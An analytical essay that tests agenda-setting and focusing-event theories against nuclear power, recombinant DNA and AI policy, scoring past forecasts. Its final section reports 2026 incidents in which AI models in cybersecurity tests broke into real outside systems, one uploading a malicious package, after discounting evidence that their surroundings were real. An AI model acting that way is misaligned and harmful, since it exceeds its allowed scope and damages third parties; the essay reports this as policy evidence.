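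They developed the theory from American cases, so other countries are a fair test. By 2006 researchers had found the same pattern in Britain, Denmark, Germany, France and Belgium, as well as in American states, local governments and Texas school districts. A 2009 comparison of eight Western democracies found strikingly similar patterns. Any of these studies could have found a bell curve instead, but Baumgartner and colleagues report that no study of public budgets had. The verdict is **predicted**.

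Ruling out a bell curve was a weak test, though, because pooling programmes that differ in volatility can also produce a high kurtosis. If half of a government's programmes have changes that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%, and the other half follow one with a standard deviation of 10%, the combined figures have a kurtosis of about 5.6. This happens without any programme having a burst of attention or losing a monopoly. The budget tests are therefore much stronger evidence for the pattern than for its cause.

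Baumgartner and Jones also claimed that some parts of government change in larger jumps than others. Passing a law takes more agreement than holding a hearing, so pressure should build up for longer and produce larger jumps. In American data, changes in newspaper coverage, hearings and the introduction of bills did have less extreme distributions than changes in laws and budgets. Researchers later found the same contrast between early and late stages of policymaking when they compared the United States, Denmark and Belgium. This claim also counts as **predicted**, and it is harder to explain away because it specifies which distribution should be more extreme.

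A similar ranking by level of government is weaker evidence. Researchers expected small budget categories to jump more than the large ones that contain them, and found that they did. But when many small changes are added together, increases and cuts partly cancel out, which pushes the distribution of changes in the total towards a bell curve whatever the politics.

The original explanation relied on the many venues of the American system, but France, a much more centralised state, has a similar distribution. Baumgartner and colleagues concluded that they needed a broader theory, and now trace the pattern to the limits of human and organisational attention. In *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (2017), Walgrave, Vliegenthart and colleagues objected that nobody had substantiated this link. Using American news coverage and congressional hearings, they found that one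 more story on a topic had a larger effect on hearings during a "media storm", a sudden surge of coverage, than in ordinary times. The theory requires this kind of uneven response, although hearings are far removed from laws.

### No dates and no directions

Researchers call this the "earthquake" model of budgeting, and its limits resemble those of earthquake forecasting. Seismologists can say roughly how often large earthquakes occur in a region, but not when the next one will come. Baumgartner and colleagues write that in policy, "we cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations". They expect a large change to be under way somewhere in government almost all the time, but do not say where.

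They don't predict its direction either. Baumgartner and Jones describe waves of enthusiasm that build up an industry's privileges and waves of criticism that destroy them. Growing attention to AI could therefore lead to either a testing law or a law that protects developers from state regulation. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, they also concede that scholars who study a single stable institution have been much more successful at prediction than those who study policy. That fits the record of Nay's model, which relies on the regular habits of one legislature.

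### Nuclear power after the founding case

American nuclear policy since 1990 provides a test of the theory on later events. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept its authority and its cautious procedures for decades, as one would expect if a punctuation locks in new institutions. But Baumgartner and Jones did not say how long such periods last. A revival in 1995 would therefore have fit the theory as well as one in 2025, and the claim that a new settlement will last cannot be proved wrong as stated.

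An early revival of nuclear construction largely failed. In 2005 Congress offered tax credits and loan guarantees for new reactors, and between 2007 and 2009 companies applied for licences to build more than two dozen. Two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024. They cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Cheap natural gas and flat demand for electricity removed the reason to build most of the others, and the 2011 Fukushima accident added to the doubts.

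The later changes went further. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 told the commission to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy, and it cut fees for companies with advanced designs. The Senate passed the bill containing the act by 88 votes to 2. In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders, which set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. One told the commission to rewrite its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Others created ways for the energy and defence departments to approve some reactors themselves. Supporters of the industry were now moving decisions to friendlier venues, as its opponents had done in the 1970s.

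The theory explains the overhaul of nuclear regulation in 2024 and 2025 only after the fact. The public image had improved, as Gallup found that 44% of Americans favoured nuclear energy in 2016 and 61% in 2025. However, 62% had favoured it in 2010, when the 2005 law was already in place and applications were waiting, and no comparable overhaul followed. A defender could reply that the venues had not yet changed in 2010, or that electricity demand was flat then and is rising now. Both replies are plausible, but Baumgartner and Jones never specified how far an image must improve, or for how long, before policy follows, so no outcome could disprove the claim, as stated, that a new image brings rapid change.

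Another of their claims, that a major change requires an issue to be high on the national agenda, comes closer to being testable. The ADVANCE Act passed with little public argument, inside a bill about fire departments, so it would contradict the claim if it counts as a major change. If they replied that the act was modest and that the major change came with the president's four orders, the requirement would be impossible to break, because a president who signs four orders on a subject has by definition put it on the agenda. To test the claim, researchers would have to define a major change and measure attention beforehand, for instance by counting hearings and news stories in the year before each law.

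The theory could not be used to forecast the revival because it does not explain what would improve an industry's image. Baumgartner and colleagues say they could not have foreseen the date, so they made no testable claim about it. Most of the people who forecast a revival in the 2000s were in the industry, and they were about fifteen years early.

An advocacy group could still turn the account into a forecast about AI. It might say that if, over a full year, critical news stories about AI companies outnumber favourable ones by two to one and three congressional committees hold their first hearings on AI, there is a 15% chance of a federal testing law within the next two years. These numbers are illustrative. To find out whether the conditions matter, the group would have to record the same measures for other industries, including those where coverage turned hostile and Congress did nothing.

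## When will an issue get attention? Policy windows

Kingdon set out to explain why officials take up an issue at one time and not another. If his multiple streams framework can predict that timing, it gives an advocacy group with two years of funding a date, which punctuated equilibrium theory does not.

### Three streams and two kinds of window

The framework assumes that officials are short of time and often don't know what they want until late in the process. Better information may not help them. *Travelling Far and Wide* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) uses COVID-19 as an example. People could treat it as a matter of public health, civil rights or economic policy, and more data would not have settled which it was. AI is at least as ambiguous, since a senator can see it as a threat to jobs, a race with China or a danger to children. Whoever gets the senator to settle on one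 of these narrows the list of possible laws.

The problem stream contains conditions that might come to be seen as problems. Officials notice them through indicators such as the crime rate, through focusing events, and through feedback on existing programmes. People usually react to an indicator only when it changes. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, point out that 10% unemployment attracts little notice in a country where it is always 10%, but a lot in one where it has just risen from 6%. The stream is ready once somebody has also persuaded officials that the government should deal with the condition.

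In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals and spend years getting one another used to them. A proposal is more likely to survive if it is technically feasible and affordable, fits the specialists' values and could plausibly win a majority. The stream is ready when at least one workable proposal exists. Cairney and Zahariadis add that officials may give a problem sustained attention only if they know a solution is available, so a finished draft may help get an issue noticed.

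The politics stream covers the government, the legislature, interest groups and the "national mood", meaning what officials believe the public thinks. The stream is ready when an elected leader, such as a minister or committee chair, backs the proposal and is willing to look for a majority, even if none exists yet. Herweg and colleagues call this leader a political entrepreneur, as distinct from a policy entrepreneur, who may hold no office.

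Windows open in the problem stream or the politics stream, never in the policy stream, so having a bill ready does not open one. A problem window opens when an indicator worsens sharply or a crisis occurs, and governments are most likely to act if they think their re-election is at risk. In Reimut Zohlnhöfer's 2016 study of German labour reforms, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had promised to bring unemployment down to a specific number, but his government took up the issue only about six months before the next election. A political window opens when the government changes or the mood shifts. The entrepreneur then has to show that the proposal suits the new government's programme, whether or not any problem has worsened.

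Once an issue is on the agenda, the decision window opens. The elected sponsor then has to assemble the votes and, according to Herweg and colleagues, can use package deals, concessions and manipulation. Signé describes a 2024 revision by Øvald, who found that the first stage produces a commitment to act rather than a finished proposal. If that is right, a group that wrote the AI testing bill could get Congress to promise a law and then have little say over its content.

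### A checklist to fill in before the event

The core hypothesis of Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer is that agenda change becomes more likely if a policy window opens, the three streams are ready and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. A forecaster can turn each part into a question and answer it from dated records. The last question below applies to the decision window.

| Question | Evidence that must predate the outcome |
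|---|---|
| Do officials see a problem? | Speeches and hearings, or an indicator that has worsened |
| Is there a workable proposal? | A drafted text, an estimate of its cost, statements by specialists |
| Does an elected leader back it? | A named chair or minister who has promised to push it |
| Has a window opened? | A change of government in the past six months, or a crisis that officials connect to their re-election |
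| Is a policy entrepreneur pushing it? | A named person or group that has testified, lobbied and circulated drafts |
| Can the sponsor find a majority? | Committee votes, leaders' public positions, a larger bill to attach it to |

A "no" to any of the first five questions should lower the forecast probability that the issue will reach the agenda, but the hypothesis includes no figure for how much. Even five "yes" answers shouldn't make a forecaster very confident, because Cairney and Zahariadis say that most windows close before anyone uses them.

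### What the quantitative tests found

Few researchers have tested the framework on more than a handful of cases, as Engler and Herweg (2019) observed in *Of barriers to entry for medium and large n multiple streams applications*. The nearest thing to a full test, DeLeo and Chow's (2024) *Testing the Multiple Streams Framework in US State Legislatures*, covers attention to climate adaptation, such as flood protection, in one state, Massachusetts. DeLeo and Chow measured attention over time from the reports of a news service that covers state government proceedings from start to finish. They used a regression model for counts to estimate the effects of all three streams, and traced the sequence of events to study policy windows and the work of policy entrepreneurs.

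Changes in the politics stream, mainly the election of a Republican governor, explained most of the rise and fall in attention. The claim that attention shifts when the government changes therefore counts as **predicted**, though the evidence is one change of party in one state, and other events at about the same time could have contributed. The direction would have been hard to forecast, because Cairney and Zahariadis expect politicians to favour issues that their party "owns", and most Americans would have seen climate change as a Democratic issue.

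In *Using the Multiple Streams Framework to Connect Policy Adoption to Implementation*, Fowler (2022) used a larger sample, with twenty years of data on how American states carried out federal environmental policy. Fowler estimated policymaking and implementation together, because a state's record on one may affect the other. The effect of politics depended on the state's existing policies and problems. This supports Kingdon's idea that the streams matter in combination, but Fowler measured what governments did rather than what they paid attention to.

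A third group of researchers, Shephard, Ellersiek and colleagues, compared 24 campaigns to influence policy in 20 countries, including some outside rich democracies, in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach in new political contexts*. The charity Oxfam and its partners ran the campaigns. Oxfam had picked them at random for independent review, so it hadn't hand-picked its successes. The researchers looked for combinations of conditions that went with success and found two that led to a change of policy. They say they meant to refine the framework's concepts, not to test it.

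### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1978

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried about what might escape from a laboratory. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions that matched the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

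The guidelines bound researchers who took federal money. Private companies could ignore them. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, and universities began to fear a different rule in every town. Environmental groups petitioned for binding regulations in November, and in March 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended a national law. A forecaster could have filled in the checklist at that point:

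| Question | Answer in March 1977 |
|---|---|
| Do officials see a problem? | Yes. Senators had held hearings, and the federal committee had confirmed that companies were exempt. |
| Is there a workable proposal? | Yes. Congress could extend the NIH guidelines to everybody. |
| Does an elected leader back it? | Yes. Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Paul Rogers chaired the two health subcommittees. |
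| Has a window opened? | Yes, a political one. President Carter had taken office in January. |
| Is a policy entrepreneur pushing it? | Yes. Environmental groups wanted binding rules, and so did officials inside the government. |
| Can the sponsor find a majority? | Probably. Democrats held both chambers and the presidency, and the administration was preparing its own bill. |

The first five answers suggest that the issue would reach the agenda, and it did. Members of that Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, and a Senate committee approved Kennedy's, which would have created an independent commission to regulate the research.

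None of the bills became law. In June 1977 more than 130 scientists at a research conference signed a letter warning Congress against overregulation, and the American Society for Microbiology organised a lobbying effort. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, the same month concluded that the weakened strain of bacteria used in most laboratories could not become a germ that causes epidemics. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill in September. A House bill cleared a committee in 1978 but never reached the floor. No accident had occurred, and the NIH soon began relaxing its guidelines.

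The checklist would not have forecast this failure. A forecast in March 1977 that gave a law a 70% chance would have a squared error of 0.49, against 0.01 for a forecast of 10% based on how few proposals pass. On adoption, the verdict is **mispredicted**. In March many scientists still wanted a national law, partly because it might override local rules in places like Cambridge, so it would be hindsight to put a "no" in the table on the grounds that specialists had never accepted federal licensing. Scientists' opinion changed over the summer, as the apparent danger shrank and the bills became stricter.

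A stricter reading, which requires a threat to re-election, does better on this bill. A forecaster using it would have doubted the bill, because nobody in Congress would have lost a seat over bacteria. But the same reading would have ruled out the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which became law though few voters had heard of it. The bacteria case is also not a perfectly clean test, because Kingdon was interviewing people in Washington about health policy in the same years.

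Berg and his colleagues asked for a pause before anybody had worked out a set of rules. Hemesath and Wenzelburger (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, argue that governments do something similar when they know very little about a danger, falling back on a rule of thumb, such as the precautionary principle, and improvising. If this is common, action does not require a ready proposal in the policy stream. Allowing for this exception makes the framework more realistic, but it also removes a condition that evidence could have contradicted, unless researchers say beforehand how little officials must know for the exception to apply.

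### AI in Congress since 2023

Congress dealt with AI before most voters thought about it. In January 2021 it created a national AI research programme in the annual defence bill. Attention grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums with executives, researchers and campaigners that autumn. Members introduced more than 150 bills about AI in 2023 and 2024.

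Testing and licensing met only part of the checklist in late 2023. Officials saw a problem and plenty of entrepreneurs were at work, but there was no agreed proposal. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had an outline for a licensing body, others preferred disclosure rules, and Schumer's group ended in May 2024 with a "roadmap" that left the bills to the committees. It's also doubtful that a window had opened, because ChatGPT was a popular product and not a crisis that threatened anyone's seat. A political window had opened for opponents of such rules by January 2025, when President Trump revoked his predecessor's order requiring developers to report safety tests to the government. That September, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced systems to an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. By late 2026 Congress had still not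 passed a general testing requirement.

A forecaster using the checklist would have been right about all this, but so would one who answered "no" to every AI bill. A proposal that passed is a more useful comparison. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them. The problem was easy to see, since boys at several American schools had made fake nude pictures of classmates. The bill was short, and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but the House did not act before the session ended. After the change of government, Melania Trump campaigned for the bill, the House approved it by 409 votes to 2, and the president signed it in May 2025.

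Every item on the list was in place for this law and several were missing for the testing bill, as Kingdon's theory would lead us to expect. But the contrast looks so neat partly because we already know that one of them passed. Nobody published that forecast in 2024, so the verdict is **explained afterwards**.

Campaigners often assume that public concern will get Congress to pay attention to an issue. The political scientist Daniel Schiff tested this for AI in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024). He collected about five million Twitter posts on AI by the public, and others by members of Congress from 2017 to 2020, and sorted them by whether they treated AI as an economic, ethical or geopolitical issue. He then used time-series models to test whether changes in one group's posts came before changes in the other's.

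The public did lead. Signé notes that this differs from a 2019 study of many issues by Pablo Barberá and colleagues, which found that the public played no strong part in setting the agenda. But Schiff found the effect only for posts about AI's economic side, not for posts about its ethics, although members of Congress were talking about ethics more and more. Posting is a low-effort form of attention, and all of these posts predate ChatGPT. If the pattern has lasted, public worry about jobs is more likely to help an advocacy group get Congress's attention than public worry about whether AI systems are safe or fair.

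Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff studied the entrepreneur's side of the process in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023). Working with an AI policy organisation, they emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators. They randomly assigned each legislator to receive a story about AI's effects, expert information or a plainer message, and recorded whether the legislators followed the links and took an interest in a webinar. The stories worked as well as the expert information, and both drew more engagement than the plainer message.

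Because the Schiffs assigned the messages at random, the differences are very likely due to the messages. This is stronger evidence than any case study can offer that entrepreneurs can gain officials' attention by how they present an issue, so the claim counts as **predicted**. But it covers only a small step, since a legislator who clicks on a link may not go on to schedule a hearing, let alone sponsor a bill.

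### Windows that people notice only afterwards

Sabatier complained that policy windows seem to appear "as deus ex machina in ex post argumentation", in Cairney and Zahariadis's words. An analyst who already knows the outcome can conveniently bring in a window to explain it.

Defenders of the framework accept much of this. Cairney and Zahariadis concede that researchers have not fully explained how to tell that a window has opened. They suggest using events that can be dated independently, such as national elections and annual budgets, and describing each window by its size and duration. Recurring windows have a predictable length, unlike those that follow disasters. DeLeo and colleagues point to a network of scholars who now share a set of hypotheses and test them in different countries.

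Another reply is to count the windows that opened without leading to a policy change. In a 1996 article on the sale of Britain's state railway, Nikolaos Zahariadis identified four political windows and two problem windows between 1974 and 1992. British Rail stayed in public ownership through most of them before Parliament voted to privatise it in 1993. His comparison of the failures with the eventual success suggested that the entrepreneur's position and strategy explained much of the difference. This answers Sabatier's charge better than any new definition, because readers can see how often a window opened without producing change. Few other researchers have made such counts.

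Even when windows have known dates, a researcher needs a comparison to show that they matter. Suppose the first six months of every two-year Congress count as a window. Windows are then open a quarter of the time, so about a quarter of new issues would reach the agenda during one by chance. Chance would put 20 or more out of 40 issues in those months less than once in a thousand tries, so it would be a poor explanation for such a result. But unfinished bills die at the end of each Congress, and members reintroduce them in a rush at the start of the next. To separate that rush from the effect of a window, the researcher would have to compare the Congresses that followed a change of party control with those that didn't.

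Until somebody does this for many issues, the core hypothesis as stated cannot be proved wrong, because "more likely" has no number or comparison group attached to it. The checklist makes this easy to fix. When a new Congress meets in January 2027, an advocacy group could fill in the six answers for twenty proposals on different subjects, including several it dislikes, and write down a probability for each. It could also ask someone who has never heard of Kingdon to assign probabilities from the sponsors' names and parties alone, then compare the two sets of Brier scores when the Congress ends.

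## What happens after an accident?

Many plans for AI safety rely on a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to frighten governments but small enough to leave them time to act. A group with such a plan can write a bill requiring AI testing and wait for an accident, rather than try to persuade Congress in ordinary times. Whether this is sensible depends on how often accidents lead to new laws and whether anyone can predict which ones will.

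### What counts as a focusing event

Birkland defines a *potential* focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign that greater harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or group of people, and officials and the public learn of the event at about the same time. The event is "potential" because it may not focus anybody's attention. An analyst can therefore identify one on the day it happens, without knowing what follows. Birkland (2018) argued that Kingdon's original idea of a focusing event was too broad.

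The narrower definition leaves out some very large events. COVID-19 spread over weeks and reached every country. Researchers decided that the pandemic didn't fit the definition, although it took over the agendas of Congress and the national news media.

Birkland found that most focusing events change which issues dominate a policy area, but what happens next depends largely on which groups are organised. American hurricanes mostly led to hearings about relief money, because few experts were pressing for better preparation. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers pressed for research and stronger buildings. After an oil spill, environmental groups and the oil industry argued in public about what it meant.

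Congress had considered bills on oil-spill liability since the 1970s without passing a general law. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990. Warning-shot plans assume this pattern, in which a bill is already waiting when an accident happens, but under Birkland's theory, an accident doesn't guarantee a law.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

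The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 released little radiation but drew enormous news coverage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission soon required plants to have approved emergency plans. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. Italy held a referendum in 1987 and closed its reactors, and Finland put off building a new one for almost two decades. But Britain approved a new reactor in 1987, and France kept building them.

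*Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei 2013) used annual data on 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 to estimate how accidents affected the capacity of reactors under construction, controlling for energy use and economic conditions. Three Mile Island had no worldwide effect. Chernobyl reduced construction, but in some regions the effect wore off after ten to thirty years. Countries that were already building reactors tended to continue building them.

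The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann got a different answer in 2012. According to Csereklyei, he modelled the decision to build a plant and found that both accidents made it less likely. The two researchers measured different things, so both could be right, but the effect of Three Mile Island isn't settled.

The timing also makes it hard to attribute the decline in reactor construction to accidents. Construction began to decline in about 1977, before Three Mile Island (1979) and Chernobyl (1986). According to Hoffman and Durlak (2016), in *The Shelf Life of a Socio-Technical Disaster*, companies began work on 35 to 40 reactors a year at the peak between 1968 and 1978, and on no more than five a year by the mid-1990s. The number of working reactors levelled off at about 430 after 1990, but Hoffman and Durlak can't tell whether this was because of Chernobyl or because the market was full.

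*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) examined which groups used Chernobyl to oppose nuclear power. It found that the growth of nuclear plants fell immediately after the accident and did not recover, mainly because democracies stopped building them. In the United States, fossil-fuel companies gave more to congressional campaigns after the accident. Members who received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often, which had not been true before. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely than other Labour members to speak against nuclear power. They were no more likely to speak about other safety issues, so a general concern for safety probably doesn't explain the change.

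This evidence is observational, and some American companies may have given money to politicians who were already changing their minds. But the British comparison is a good test of Birkland's claim that already organised groups will use an accident, because Birkland built the theory on American cases. The verdict is **predicted**. Makarin and colleagues studied nuclear power's competitors, not safety campaigners. After an AI accident, the comparable groups might be trade unions or industries that are losing business to AI.

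### One accident and 35 countries

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Every government with a nuclear programme had to respond to the same accident at the same time, so the accident alone can't explain why their responses differed. *The Global Political Aftershocks of the Fukushima-Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (Bratt, 2012) sorts 35 countries by what they did. *Climate policies after Fukushima* (Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka, 2013) covers Japan, Germany and Britain in more detail.

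| Country | Before March 2011 | Response by the end of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | In 2010 the government extended the lives of 17 reactors, undoing a phase-out agreed in 2000 | Closed eight reactors at once and passed a law to close the rest by 2022 |
| Japan | Planned to raise nuclear power from 30% of electricity to 50% by 2030 | Took all reactors offline by May 2012, restarted two, set up a new regulator and adopted a goal of no nuclear power in the 2030s |
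| Switzerland | A vote in February 2011 had supported replacing old reactors | Decided to phase out its five reactors by 2034 |
| Italy | Had no reactors, but the government planned to build some | Voters rejected the plan in June 2011 |
| Belgium | In 2009 the government put off an earlier phase-out | Agreed to close all seven reactors by 2025, if it could find other electricity at a reasonable price |
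| United Kingdom | Planned new reactors | Reviewed safety, made minor changes and kept the plan |
| France | Got about three-quarters of its electricity from 58 reactors | Reviewed safety and kept the reactors, though a new president promised to rely on them less |
| United States | Companies had applied to build 26 reactors | Reviewed safety and approved four new reactors in early 2012 |

Bratt reports that all the countries began safety reviews immediately and that in most cases operators had to add equipment, such as backup generators. Birkland claims that a focusing event changes the agenda in its policy area, so this rise in attention counts as **predicted**, even in countries thousands of kilometres from the accident.

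Five of the 35 countries, the first five in the table, chose to give up nuclear power or stay out of it. A forecaster who believed that a big enough accident completely changes policy, and gave each country an 80% chance of making that choice, would have had a Brier score of 0.55. One who gave each country a 0% chance would have scored 0.14.

### Which countries changed course

Bratt compared the five countries with the other thirty. On average, the five got more of their electricity from reactors (26% against 20%) and had slightly more reactors in operation. Before the accident, one might instead have expected countries that depended heavily on reactors, or had a large nuclear industry, to keep them.

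Public support for nuclear power averaged 30% in the five countries that chose phase-outs and 39% in the others. Bratt calls public opinion a good predictor, but the evidence for this is limited. The survey took place in late May 2011, when some governments were already announcing their decisions. Support was also higher in Japan (41%) and Belgium (39%), which chose phase-outs, than in France (34%) and Canada (36%), which didn't. A forecaster would need a survey from before the accident and an estimate of how far support would fall.

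Democracy may have made a phase-out more likely without deciding the outcome. Of the 15 countries with the highest rating for political freedom, four chose a phase-out, compared with one of the other 20. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about one time in eleven. Bratt dismisses democracy as a predictor because many democracies kept their reactors, but that doesn't rule out a partial effect.

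A later analysis of 90 countries, which combined a new dataset with case studies of Germany and Japan, makes this harder to interpret. Countries with open media and stable politics were more likely to change their nuclear programmes after Fukushima, but countries where citizens had a strong voice in government were less likely to. These qualities usually go together, and few countries changed course, so small differences in the data could reverse such a result. It is also unclear how open media would have had this effect, because a separate study of public opinion found that support for nuclear power fell by similar amounts whether or not a country's press was free.

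The movements that opposed nuclear power before the accident seem more useful for predicting policy change. In *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2018) followed 12 established democracies from March 2011 to March 2013, using news agency reports, surveys, legislation, parliamentary records and newspaper editorials. They concluded that an accident is more likely to change policy when campaigners mobilise intensely, the public agrees with them, and major political allies support them. Campaigners are more likely to mobilise intensely where they can draw on an existing debate and existing organisations.

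Bernardi and colleagues present these conclusions as hypotheses for later research, so their account counts as **explained afterwards**. Forecasters could still check the conditions in the paper, and Germany met all of them. It had a strong Green Party and decades of anti-nuclear protest, and tens of thousands of people formed a human chain within days of the accident. Japan fits less well, because its anti-nuclear movement grew large only after the accident.

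A country's earlier decisions may be an even simpler guide to how it will respond to an accident. *Energy special* (Grimston, March 2012) notes that before Fukushima, Germany, Sweden, Belgium and the Netherlands had been replacing phase-out policies with plans for new reactors, and Italy had planned to return to nuclear power. Three of these five (Germany, Belgium and Italy) went back to their old policy after the accident. Only two of the other 30 countries, Japan and Switzerland, decided on a phase-out. In these cases the accident mostly revived an earlier decision. This pattern was found by looking at the outcomes, so it would need to be tested on another accident.

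Researchers have also explained Germany's response in many ways, all after the fact. Germany's risk of earthquakes and tsunamis is low, yet its response was the most extreme. *Germany's Energy and Climate Policy as an Ecology of Games* (Schneider, 2025) lists explanations based on coalition politics, the Greens' long rise, changed beliefs among leaders, the renewable energy industry and several other causes. Some researchers stress a state election in Baden-Württemberg 16 days after the accident, which they say linked the accident to national politics. Hoffman and Durlak instead emphasize the ethical message of a prominent national commission, whereas French and American officials treated the accident as a technical problem that better preparation would solve.

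### Forecasts made before and soon after Fukushima

In 2010, before the accident, the nuclear policy scholar Trevor Findlay warned that "a major nuclear accident anywhere is a major accident everywhere" and could end hopes of a nuclear revival. Thirty of 35 countries kept their policies, which is strong evidence against the first claim, so it was **mispredicted**. The second claim cannot be disproved because it is only about what could happen.

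On 23 March 2011, the Japanese technology company Fujitsu (2011) forecast that the Fukushima accident would most likely stop the expansion of nuclear power in many countries, including Japan and the United States. The forecast was right about Japan. Expansion also stalled in the United States, but regulators there approved four reactors in 2012, and cheap gas and weak demand contributed more to the stall than the accident did. Fujitsu did not specify how many countries it meant by "many", so that part of the forecast cannot be proved wrong.

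Bratt's own hypothesis in June 2012 was that Fukushima would accentuate existing conditions in each country rather than transform the industry worldwide as Chernobyl had. Six years after the accident, the Nuclear Energy Agency, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that use or have considered nuclear power, published *Impacts of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident on Nuclear Development Policies* (2017). It reported that most countries with nuclear power had not changed their policies. Since the accident, construction had started on 33 reactors, and 38 had been connected to the grid.

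Construction had slowed, however. Builders had started nearly 40 reactors in the three years before the accident, and China stopped approving new ones for a time after it. The agency's high estimate of world capacity in 2035 fell from 782 gigawatts in its 2009 forecast to 683 in its 2016 forecast. The agency blamed the drop on cheap gas, cautious investors and low demand for electricity more than on Fukushima, but conceded that the causes were hard to separate.

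The part about national policies therefore counts as **predicted**, although most governments had announced their responses by the time Bratt wrote. The claim that an accident "accentuates" existing conditions **cannot fail** as stated, because those conditions can support opposite outcomes. In 2010 Germany had both a strong anti-nuclear movement and a government that was extending the lives of its reactors, so the claim would have fitted whether Chancellor Merkel closed them or kept them open. Dei, Locatelli and colleagues compared France, Britain, Germany and Italy in *Same events, different trajectories* (2026) and reached a conclusion similar to Bratt's, but they also knew which countries had kept their reactors.

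Bratt also forecast that the change in Japan would last if the country could replace the lost electricity at a bearable cost, and that otherwise Japan would gradually return to nuclear power. It did return, though slowly. In 2015, the new government elected in December 2012 set a target of 20–22% nuclear electricity by 2030, well below the old 50%. Only five reactors had restarted by the end of 2016. Bratt was right about the direction, but his forecast covered both outcomes and he didn't specify how high a cost Japan would bear.

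Skea and colleagues made a riskier prediction, that building new plants in Japan would be extremely difficult in the near future under any government. Japan's government changed within weeks of their account, and no company has begun building a new reactor there since the accident. The verdict is **predicted**.

Fuhrmann expected countries that already had nuclear infrastructure to keep building after Fukushima, and they did. He also thought the accident had drastically lowered the chance that new countries would join them. But the United Arab Emirates, Belarus, Bangladesh, Turkey and Egypt have all started building their first nuclear power plants since 2011. His prediction about new countries was therefore wrong, unless many more would have joined without the accident.

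Csereklyei suggested in early 2013 that the Fukushima accident might have a larger and longer effect on places nearer to it. This was true of Japan and Taiwan, where public opposition led to a planned phase-out. But China and South Korea kept ambitious nuclear plans, while Germany, about 9,000 kilometres away, closed its last reactors in 2023. Distance wasn't a reliable guide after Chernobyl either. The Kennan Institute, a research centre in Washington, notes that countries closer to the site seem less affected by its memory.

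### AI incidents in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations, mainly for defence. The announcement revealed a danger before it had harmed anyone. Birkland's definition of a focusing event allows for this, but there was no accident and no particular group of victims.

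The events of that summer come closer to a warning shot. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems.

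These break-ins were sudden and rare, but they did little damage. The companies knew about them before the public did, so they had the first chance to explain what had happened. Nobody could have filmed the break-ins, whereas television crews had reached Fukushima within days.

The conditions that Bernardi and colleagues identified are partly in place in the United States. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI is developing too fast. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed mandatory evaluation a year earlier, so there were political allies and a bill. Intense mobilisation seems to be missing, since nothing comparable to the German protests followed the disclosures.

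Some official actions are easy to link to these events, and others clearly began before them:

| Government action | Date | Did the 2026 events cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| California's law requiring large AI developers to publish safety frameworks | Signed September 2025 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, with similar duties | Signed December 2025 | No |
| Treasury secretary and Federal Reserve chair meet the heads of large banks | April 2026 | Yes. They met to discuss the risks from Mythos. |
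| Illinois law requiring yearly independent audits from 2028 | Signed July 2026 | Legislators voted before Anthropic's first disclosure. Mythos may have helped, but nobody has shown it. |
| China's planning agency promises to speed up AI legislation | November 2026 | Cannot yet judge. The government had planned an AI law since 2023. |
| General federal testing law | Not passed by early December 2026 | Cannot yet judge |

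The Illinois law would be evidence that warning shots work only if legislators changed their votes or the bill's text after April because of Mythos. A campaigner could easily present it as proof anyway, because the governor signed it in the same summer as the disclosures.

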